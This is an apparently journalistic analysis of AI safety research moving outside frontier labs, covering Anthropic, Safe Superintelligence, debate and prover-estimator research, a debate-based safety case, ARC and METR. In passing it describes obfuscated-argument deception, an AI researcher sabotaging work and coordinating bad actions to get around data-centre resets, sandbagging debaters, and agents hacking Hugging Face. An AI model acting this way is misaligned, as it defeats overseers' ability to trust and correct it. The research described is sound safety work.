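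Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Senior staff at most companies probably couldn't write this and keep their jobs, and that openness is one of the better things about Anthropic. But the reply is a weak defence of the company. In 2021 the founders set out to make the advances that would let people build powerful AI safely. Five years and many billions of dollars later, one of the people in charge of that research says they have no plan for the most important case. Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree mainly about whether someone who believes this should stay at Anthropic.

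### The statement of November 2026

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

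The signatories are an odd mixture. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and presumably have different complaints about Anthropic. A few signatories run AI companies, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution also signed.

A long list of names proves little, so each charge should be judged separately. The charge about self-improving AI is well founded. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because it publishes the policy.

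The evidence for the charge about lobbying is more mixed. Anthropic had sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others, and possibly no better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better too, but pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

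Amodei anticipated most of the statement in his reply to Calvin three weeks earlier. He listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, keeping strict filters against biological weapons, and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees that these choices were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

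Outside comparisons give Amodei some support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, ranked nine companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic came first overall, with a C+, and in five of the six categories, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. The index's reviewers listed Anthropic among the companies that had once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course.

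Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, both signed the November statement. They think Anthropic is safer than its competitors but still not safe, which is close to what Hubinger said from inside the company. Amodei left OpenAI to show that a lab could do better, and he can fairly claim to have succeeded. But his memo set a higher standard, a company that was three-quarters public good, and that will be very hard to meet for a business with $800 billion of chips to pay for.

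## Safe Superintelligence: a lab without products

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. Unlike Anthropic's founders, who soon needed paying customers to fund their frontier models, they planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

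### One goal and no products

*Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the launch statement, in which the founders promised to avoid "management overhead or product cycles". They wrote that their team, investors and business model were aligned with the company's goal, and that the business model was "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They didn't explain how SSI would pay its bills, or whether it would cap investors' returns, as OpenAI had done.

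Sutskever said he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of moderating content on websites, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* The founders wrote on their website that they would work on safety and capabilities "in tandem", advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup*). Sutskever had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to align powerful models, and at SSI he would also try to build one.

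Sutskever has not said that he left because OpenAI gave that team too little compute. In his farewell, he wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI's old exit agreements were still in force, so the farewell is weak evidence of what he thought. But Nolan found that Sutskever had still not criticized OpenAI in public by February 2025. He explained the new company by saying he had found "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on".

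### Billions without revenue

| Date | Investment | Amount | Valuation of SSI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First round | $1 billion | $5 billion | Business Day |
| April 2025 | Second round, led by Greenoaks | $2 billion | $32 billion | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Nvidia | About $5 billion, as reported | Not disclosed | FutureSearch |

SSI had ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion, Business Day (2024) reported. The money was all cash, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). AI startups often receive part of their funding as credits for one company's cloud computing service, which ties them to that supplier. Because SSI received cash, it was freer to choose its cloud provider.

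Seven months later, investors valued the company at more than six times as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* relays a Financial Times report that even investors had been given only limited insight into the research, so they can't have based the valuation on its results. They were mostly betting on Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up neural networks, and had later been OpenAI's chief scientist. SSI shows that a researcher can leave a lab and raise billions without revenue, but very few researchers have a record like his.

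In mid-2025 Meta offered to buy SSI, and Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta anyway, Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why a co-founder would leave if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that the move had let Gross turn his stake into money sooner, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. This explanation is plausible but contains no information about the research.

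The largest investment came on July 27, 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced that its money and access to its new Vera Rubin chips would let SSI increase its compute by an order of magnitude. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected to do this within 12 months and said its research had become "worth scaling". Neither company disclosed the size of the investment or of SSI's existing compute.

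FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a forecast from autumn 2026, estimates that Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion and has roughly 50 employees. That is around $160 million per employee, as much as the nonprofit Resolution's entire grant.

So far the founders have kept their promise to put research before products. Sutskever turned down Meta, and after more than two years SSI still sells nothing. But anyone who buys shares in a company worth $32 billion expects it to make a lot of money eventually. When Patel asked how SSI would do that, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. Nobody outside the company knows how much influence the investors have.

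SSI also depends on companies with interests of their own. Alphabet, which invested in SSI in 2025, owns Google DeepMind, and The Decoder reported that SSI was then running mainly on Google's chips. Nvidia, also an investor, sells competing chips, and Globes expected SSI to spend much of Nvidia's investment on them. Although the founders have avoided depending on customers, they depend more on their suppliers as SSI uses more compute.

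### Alignment as a problem of generalization

Sutskever's interview with Patel is the fullest public account of what SSI studies. His main claim is that AI models generalize "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations.

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student seems to have a more general talent. He thinks today's models resemble the first student, since companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that does brilliantly on a difficult test can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring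 back the first while fixing the second.

People also need less supervision. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each turn of the wheel, because the teenager can already sense how well it is going. Machine learning researchers call such an estimate a value function. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives any score. With a value function, it could learn from a mistake much earlier, as a chess player who carelessly loses a piece knows the move was bad before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he considers poor generalization the more fundamental problem. He told Patel that he had many opinions about how to solve it but could not discuss them.

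Sutskever thinks the same weakness may explain why alignment is hard. A model's grasp of human values is fragile, and so is its ability to act on them in new situations. He suggests that both are cases of unreliable generalization. If he is right, the same discovery could make AI more capable and easier to align, so it would make sense for one company to work on capability and alignment together.

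The theory leaves out the important possibility that a system might understand human values perfectly well and not care about them. Plenty of people who generalize well do terrible things. Sutskever does propose that AI should care about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier to achieve than concern for humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient and may come to understand others with the same machinery it uses to understand itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so humans would be a tiny minority. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He also said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, but he wasn't sure how.

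He also did not explain how to make a model care about something as abstract as sentient life. He finds it mysterious that evolution produced something similar in people. It is easy to see how genes could make people like the smell of food, because the nose detects chemicals, but people also care about their standing in society, which no organ detects. He had wondered whether evolution ties such desires to a particular location in the brain, but gave up the idea because children who have lost half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

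### From a straight shot to gradual release

SSI's founders called their plan a "straight shot" to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered "maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of what he called the rat race, in which market competition forces companies to make difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time, and because he had come to see great value in people seeing powerful AI out in the world.

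He told Patel that over the previous year he had begun to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. Even people who work on AI find it hard to imagine how powerful future systems will be, he said, so "you've got to be showing the thing". He expects governments, the public and the companies themselves to take safety more seriously once they have seen such systems. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them.

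Sutskever also said that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the only question was what SSI would release first. This is compatible with the founding promise of a single product, but the product he now describes is far from finished. He imagines something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know much yet and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Such a system would be hard to certify as safe, even with thorough testing before release, because it would keep learning afterwards and might come to behave quite differently from the version that passed the tests.

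Early releases would also expose SSI to some of the market pressure that its founders set out to avoid. Customers and investors would compare its models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give SSI a reason to hurry out the next one. It may well be worth accepting this pressure to find faults while they are still small.

The company has not formally changed its plan. Eight months after the interview, the Nvidia announcement still described SSI as a straight-shot lab with "one goal and one product". In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days, and Globes reported a rumour that the model could keep learning after training, but no launch followed.

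Sutskever forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He expected the methods other companies were using to improve for a while and then "peter out". Five months later, Anthropic's agents beat human researchers at weak-to-strong training, with little sign that those methods were petering out. If the other companies reach superintelligence by their own methods first, SSI's safety research may arrive too late to affect how they build it.

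### Whether superalignment continues at SSI

Of the four signs that an agenda has survived, SSI most clearly has enough compute. Even before the Nvidia deal, Sutskever argued that SSI had more compute for research than people assumed, because larger companies spend much of theirs on serving customers and many of their researchers work on product features. He also pointed out that famous ideas began with relatively little compute. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and each experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64.

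Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said OpenAI had to divide this among many projects. Suppose SSI spends $1 billion a year on experiments and OpenAI splits $5 billion equally among ten projects. SSI could then spend twice as much on a single idea as OpenAI spends on each project. But if SSI had 50 ideas to test, as Patel suggested it might, it could spend only $20 million on each. Sutskever's argument works for a company that knows roughly what it is looking for. He accepted that building the best possible system takes much more compute, which is presumably why SSI wanted Nvidia's compute.

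SSI's researchers also have white-box access to whatever models they train, without having to ask another company. This is a big advantage over a nonprofit, although nobody outside SSI knows how capable those models are.

There is much less evidence that the superalignment team itself moved to SSI. Its weak-to-strong paper had twelve authors, and Sutskever is the only one known to have joined the company. Levy was not an author, and Jan Leike took the rest of the team's plan to Anthropic. Other former members may work at SSI, but the company has not presented itself as the team's new home.

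At most, part of the research question has survived. Sutskever's interest in why models generalize so unreliably could easily have grown out of the weak-to-strong experiments. But the superalignment team's central plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, and Sutskever now complains that every company is fixated on self-improving AI, a closely related idea. He thinks there is something better to build. He mentioned debate to Patel only as an example of how other researchers make AI systems compete.

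Sutskever said from early on that he was pursuing a different goal, so it would be unfair to call SSI a failed attempt to save superalignment.

### What secrecy protects

SSI has released no results that others can check. When the Nvidia deal was announced, the company had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). FutureSearch still counted no model, product or paper by the autumn.

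There is a serious argument for secrecy. If SSI has found a much better way for machines to learn, publishing it would give the method to every other lab, including careless ones. And if alignment is a problem of generalization, SSI might be unable to describe its safety findings without explaining how to make AI more powerful. Sutskever expects that even releasing a model would show rivals that something different was possible and prompt them to look for it.

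But he has not given danger as his reason. He told Patel that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and that circumstances made it hard to go into detail. A company protecting a commercial advantage could say the same. Both motives may be present, and outsiders cannot tell which matters more.

SSI has also shown that it can let outsiders see its closely guarded research when it wants to. Nvidia invested after getting what it called "rare access" to that research. Its willingness to invest billions after seeing the work is some evidence that the work is good, but Nvidia also gained a large customer and had no particular need to judge whether the research made AI safer. The announcement mentions no independent safety evaluator with the same access. SSI could arrange a confidential safety review without publishing anything dangerous.

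SSI could also publish selectively. OpenAI described its weak-to-strong experiments in detail and released code without giving away GPT-4. SSI could similarly state which safety problem it is trying to solve, how it would recognize success, or which approaches have failed. FutureSearch notes that Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing safety research while keeping the rest private. Such papers would help bring about the cooperation between rival companies that he predicts. Other companies might also use SSI's safety ideas in their own models, which is important if one of those companies builds superintelligence first.

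SSI is so secretive that outsiders currently can't tell whether it has kept its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities. FutureSearch gives it an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026. That may be slightly too high, because FutureSearch misdates the interview to July 2026 and treats Sutskever's softer position on releases as recent. It also gives a 42% chance that SSI will show the public nothing through 2028, more than a year after the superalignment team had hoped to solve its core problem.

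## Nonprofits and government institutes as new homes for safety research

Geoffrey Irving has worked on debate, a method of scalable oversight, at four organizations in eight years. He helped invent it at OpenAI, then continued at Google DeepMind, UK AISI and, since June 2026, Resolution. Unlike Safe Superintelligence, Irving and his colleagues published their research as they went, so readers can see what each employer added.

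### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train models on questions too hard for the human judges that RLHF relies on. Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so training rewards each debater for exposing the other's mistakes.

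Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on vacation, and a judge will pick the winner. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. Alaska and Bali differ in many ways, but the judge has to settle only the last point in dispute. This method of debate depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

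An example from mathematics illustrates how much a weak judge could learn this way. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170, and the judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check them all. Alice must say how many of her primes are below 500 and how many are above, and her counts must add up to 170. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. She splits that half in two, Bob picks a quarter with a wrong count, and after about ten rounds only one number is in dispute, which the judge checks. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a billion numbers would take about 30.

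Irving and his co-authors put this in general terms using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources it takes to solve them. Let *H* be the judge, *q* the question, and *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on the debaters' statements. Alice can win if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

The first debater has an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, and so on through each round, until the judge agrees with her. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve (the class P). A judge who checks a single proposed answer can handle questions whose answers are easy to check (NP). With many rounds of debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues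 present it as an analogy.

Their only experiment was tiny. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and the debaters, who could see the whole image, chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. That was encouraging, but the debaters couldn't misrepresent the pixels they revealed, whereas debaters who argue in sentences can make false statements.

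### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate had other problems before Beth Barnes found the hidden flaw in her experiments at OpenAI. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how the researchers repeatedly found a dishonest tactic and changed the rules to stop it. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers made them state explicit claims and argue about one at a time. Others said something ambiguous and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the researchers' solution was to let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would have no information about which part of the argument was now in dispute.

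They had no such answer to the hidden flaw. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that isn't prime but that nobody has factored. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that it has factors. A dishonest one picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which the best computers can't do. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere, so the judge has two arguments and only a vague objection to each.

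A judge could probably see through this trick, but Barnes and Christiano found that they could build a more convincing one for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a related claim that sounds reasonable and has perhaps an even chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater has enough false claims to defend almost anything, and neither side knows which claims are false.

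They thought researchers could move forward either by looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or by looking for grounds to trust what a model has learned without checking every step. Irving has roughly followed the first approach since leaving OpenAI, and Paul Christiano the second.

### Debate at DeepMind, with and without Irving

The 2018 proof needed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. At DeepMind, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras designed rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. They published the work in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023).

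The drawback was that the debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. If they were debating whether a large program works, the side defending the program would need documentation that already answered every plausible criticism. Brown-Cohen explains in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that another AI could follow is short.

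Irving left DeepMind the month after this paper appeared, and his former colleagues continued without him. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, but on other tasks that comparison gave mixed results.

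In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote openly about their disappointment with DeepMind's experiments on debate. Theory suggested that a judge who heard a debate about a hidden text should do about as well as one who could read it, but judges did much worse. The researchers also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, which must be true for debate to work on superhuman systems. They thought the arguments were good and the models were poor judges. The debaters had not been trained by debating, so the experiments didn't test the full method.

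Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that, two years later, debate still took up most of the effort of DeepMind's group on overseeing stronger systems, though the group had not yet published its recent experiments. DeepMind therefore had not lost interest in debate when Irving left. It kept the work that requires frontier models, and Irving continued the theoretical work.

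### What UK AISI added

At UK AISI, Irving at first spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote with three others, works out what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate.

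They imagine an AI researcher that works inside an AI company and might sabotage its results. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does a week or two of human work and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Their argument has four parts:

1. Training has made the system good at debate, and it isn't holding back.
2. A system that debates this well gives bad answers in at most a small share of cases.
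3. The share stays small in use, because the developers keep training the system on new debates.
4. The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few bad actions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sabotaging a project takes ten bad actions, and that the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But a system with harmful goals could save its bad actions for one project or coordinate them across several runs. Resetting the data centre makes this harder, though the system might find ways around it.

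The first part is probably the weakest. A model might deliberately avoid a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a debater might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Nobody knows how to rule this out, and Buhl and colleagues expect that doing so will require new white-box techniques. They conclude that their argument isn't strong with current methods. Even if it were, it would apply only where no single mistake can be catastrophic.

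*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the wider effort to write safety cases for alignment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to write one to justify a system they have already built. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most, since the sketch starts with how developers train the system and continues into its use.

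The sketch relied on a new version of debate meant to deal with hidden flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gave the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim further.

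Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither of them knows which. Under the old rules, Bob can't refute her because he can't name the bad step. Now he can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the conclusion looks doubtful. To win, Alice would have to show that one of his figures is unreasonable, and she can't do that reliably because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

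Unfortunately, an honest argument can fail in the same way. If a true conclusion needs all 100 steps, Bob's small doubts about each one add up. The rules therefore work only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is. For example, a programmer could offer many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them wouldn't undermine the case for the program. Rejecting true but unstable arguments is safer than accepting false ones, but it could make the method useless for many important questions. Nobody knows yet how many of those questions have stable arguments.

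An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who work at universities in California and Texas, found and corrected the error and are now co-authors. Researchers could check this result by reading the paper carefully, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the company's production test on Claude Sonnet 4. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras still work at DeepMind, so the main theoretical advance of Irving's time in government was partly DeepMind's work.

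### Resolution's plans for debate and everything else

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had family reasons for leaving UK AISI, since it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. He planned to keep advising the institute, and he has given no sign that it had stopped supporting him.

Resolution's founding team included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI's alignment team, and four people from Timaeus. One of the four, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution said it wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It also said it wanted $100–150 million to start with, and would try to raise at least ten times as much if its first projects went well. It has since received a grant larger than that first target. Most staff will work together in Berkeley, with others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

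It has what the founders call a federated structure. A handful of research directors will each choose their own area's projects, staff and working culture, and will report to Irving. This is meant to combine the independence of small teams with the money, security and engineering of a large organization. The founders listed these areas when they launched, and said the list would depend on which directors they could hire:

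| Research area | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Rules for debate and related methods that still work when the AI is smarter than the judge |
| Learning theory | An account of how training shapes a model, and when to intervene |
| Heuristic arguments | Ways to work out what a model knows and how likely it is to do something rare |
| Game theory | Rules under which systems that pursue their own rewards still behave well |
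| Personas | An explanation of why some traits of a model change together |

The last area is only a year or two old. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start to praise dictators, apparently because it has learned from human writing that certain kinds of bad behaviour go together. Training on some good behaviour can likewise improve the rest. Irving wants to know whether such patterns will last as models become superhuman.

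Learning theory may be the most useful addition for debate. The proofs show that honesty wins if both sides play the game well enough, but not that ordinary training will ever produce such players, and they are no help if it doesn't. Irving could also have asked whether it will while at DeepMind or UK AISI, but at Resolution he can put a team of specialists on the question. Rather than prove that a neural network is safe, the founders want to prove that a training method works under certain assumptions, then get real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

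Irving has a good argument for doing this work theoretically. He said in 2026 that when models argue back and forth, they lose accuracy and their arguments break down after a couple of turns, while people can keep a debate going for hours. Experiments on such models therefore can't show what would happen in a long debate between superhuman ones. He also expects AI to speed up theory more than most research because computers can check proofs. The hard part would still be choosing the right definitions, and a correct proof about a badly chosen model of AI would be of very little use.

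The founders admit that Resolution could hurt other organizations by hiring scarce senior researchers, and that it doesn't plan to train many beginners. UK AISI has already lost people to it. Irving and Pfau, who wrote the debate safety case with two others, now work at Resolution.

### Christiano's route, and the group that became METR

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until January 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. A month before he left OpenAI, he and Barnes wrote that their ultimate goal was a mechanism for learning anything a model knows. ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* addressed the same problem without relying on debate.

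The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a method that needs very little equipment. Its researchers try to think of a plausible way a proposed algorithm could eventually fail, and if they can, they reject it, usually without building anything. This lets them consider many ideas quickly, but they concede that it could make them miss an algorithm that works only because of some feature of real AI models. They now look for mathematical explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, and hope to use these to detect misalignment.

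The centre also housed ARC Evals, a group that tested whether AI systems could do dangerous things. In September 2023 the group described what a responsible scaling policy should contain, and Anthropic adopted such a policy that year. ARC Evals had by then announced that it planned to leave ARC, and on December 4 it became a separate nonprofit called METR, while the theory work stayed at ARC.

The division was sensible because a handful of theorists can work on the same problem for years with little help, while METR needs engineers, large numbers of realistic tasks and, for its most important tests, a company's permission. In its first months, METR offered bounties for tasks that would measure how well AI agents work on their own, then began hiring people to test whether AI can do AI research. Barnes, who had moved from studying how to supervise a powerful system to studying how to tell whether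 a system has become powerful, became its head of research in April 2024.

Christiano went into government, where his website says he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at its successor, CAISI, which he now advises. In 2026 he returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director. He wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he would spend the next six months mainly on its research, which he called "an ambitious bet". Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice president of research, and Christiano expected ARC to grow quickly. ARC has listed only five full-time researchers, including the two of them, so it needs to grow if it is to do much.

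The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued its theoretical work while Christiano was in government. One of its researchers wrote that in 2025 ARC was making progress faster than at any time since 2022. That is an insider's opinion, and ARC has yet to produce a method that a lab could use on a frontier model. But it is a good sign that the work could continue while its founder was away.

In September 2026, more than five years after leaving OpenAI, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he sits on the committee that oversees safety throughout the company, including the for-profit side. He can attend meetings of the for-profit company's board but can't vote.

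Because of the appointment, Christiano will take no part in CAISI's dealings with OpenAI or in any of CAISI's model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with evaluating frontier models, which had been a large part of his work at CAISI.

### Leaving research to check on the companies

Joe Benton made a bigger change than Christiano. At Anthropic, Benton helped run the study in which AI agents searched for better methods of weak-to-strong training. At METR, Benton will work on independent checks of AI companies. The weak-to-strong research remains at Anthropic, so the move did not determine whether it survived.

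Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Like Jacob Coxon, Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped in a race, which better research wouldn't free them from. Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses under stricter rules, and let outsiders assess whether they meet minimum safety standards. Benton also notes that companies that agreed to slow down together could be sued under antitrust law, so they might need government protection.

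Safety researchers outside the labs already have incidents to investigate. Benton cites METR's inquiry into one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own researchers could have studied it, but the public would have had less reason to believe their findings.

Miles Brundage took a similar path from OpenAI to an institute focused on auditing AI companies. An auditor checks whether a company does what it says, whereas an evaluator tests what a model can do. Impartiality matters most in this kind of work, and Brundage thought nobody inside a company could be fully impartial. An alignment researcher may be able to run better experiments at a lab, but an audit loses most of its value if the lab employs the auditor.

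### What a government can give and take away

A government institute has some advantages that neither a lab nor a nonprofit can match. Irving told 80,000 Hours that UK AISI gave him access to national security experts, who know things AI researchers don't about some threats. The institute also put him close to policy. He recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that in his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

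Irving found that foreign officials took research by METR and Apollo, another independent evaluator, more seriously when UK AISI presented it alongside its own. The institute's alignment team also funded research elsewhere through a £30 million programme called the Alignment Project. Irving encountered less bureaucracy there than at DeepMind, at least when he arrived and the institute was small. He says the institute finds talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones, so people like him must be hard to replace.

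Safety research at a government institute depends on ministers and officials who control its budget, its leadership and what it may study, and who can change their minds or lose an election. A new government can end a safety agenda by replacing the institute's head or reassigning its staff, without closing the institute or dismissing any researchers.

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the American institute came under new management and was renamed CAISI, which dropped the word "safety" from its name. Christiano worked there under both administrations, so the change didn't drive out everyone who cared about safety. But having worked at a lab may disqualify a researcher from a job there, as Collin Burns found during his four days at CAISI.

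The UK institute fared better. The government changed in July 2024, three months after Irving officially started, and the institute later replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. It still published the debate safety case after both changes. Irving says the room to do useful work in government seemed to shrink for a time and has recently grown enormously. That was fortunate for UK AISI, but a research programme that needs five years of stability can't count on the same luck.

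### Which research survives outside the labs

Debate and Christiano's theory have done fairly well by the four signs of survival:

| Sign of survival | Debate | Christiano's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Same research question | Yes, since 2018 | Broadly. The aim is still to find out what a model knows, by different methods |
| Core of the same people | Only in part. Irving is the one person who worked on it at all four employers | Yes. Christiano has returned, and Hilton kept working on it |
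| Enough compute and access | Enough for proofs, but not for training frontier models to debate | Enough for theory |
| Results others can check | Yes for the theory. DeepMind's latest experiments are unpublished | Yes for the mathematics. Nobody has yet tested it on a frontier model |

These cases support the common view that theory is easier to take out of a lab than research on training frontier models. Debate is a particularly good test because it includes both. The theory has moved from one employer to the next without much trouble, while the largest known programme of experiments has stayed at DeepMind. But people know about these cases because the work continued. A theorist who left a lab, ran out of money and took a job in finance would be much harder to find.

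Debate probably didn't need Irving to bring it to other organizations, either. Sam Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a debate agenda developed with a collaborator at Anthropic and credits the 2018 paper. As with weak-to-strong generalization, publishing the idea let people elsewhere take it up. Irving's own contribution was to keep working for years on debate's hardest theoretical problem, which a reader of the paper might not have done.

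Unlike mathematical research, evaluation and auditing depend on AI companies' cooperation. METR has lasted as an independent organization since 2023, and its independence makes its findings more credible. But a company can deny it access to unreleased models. Evaluators may therefore survive outside the labs but lose access to the systems they most need to test. It is too early to judge the auditors, who will need a company's records as well as its models.

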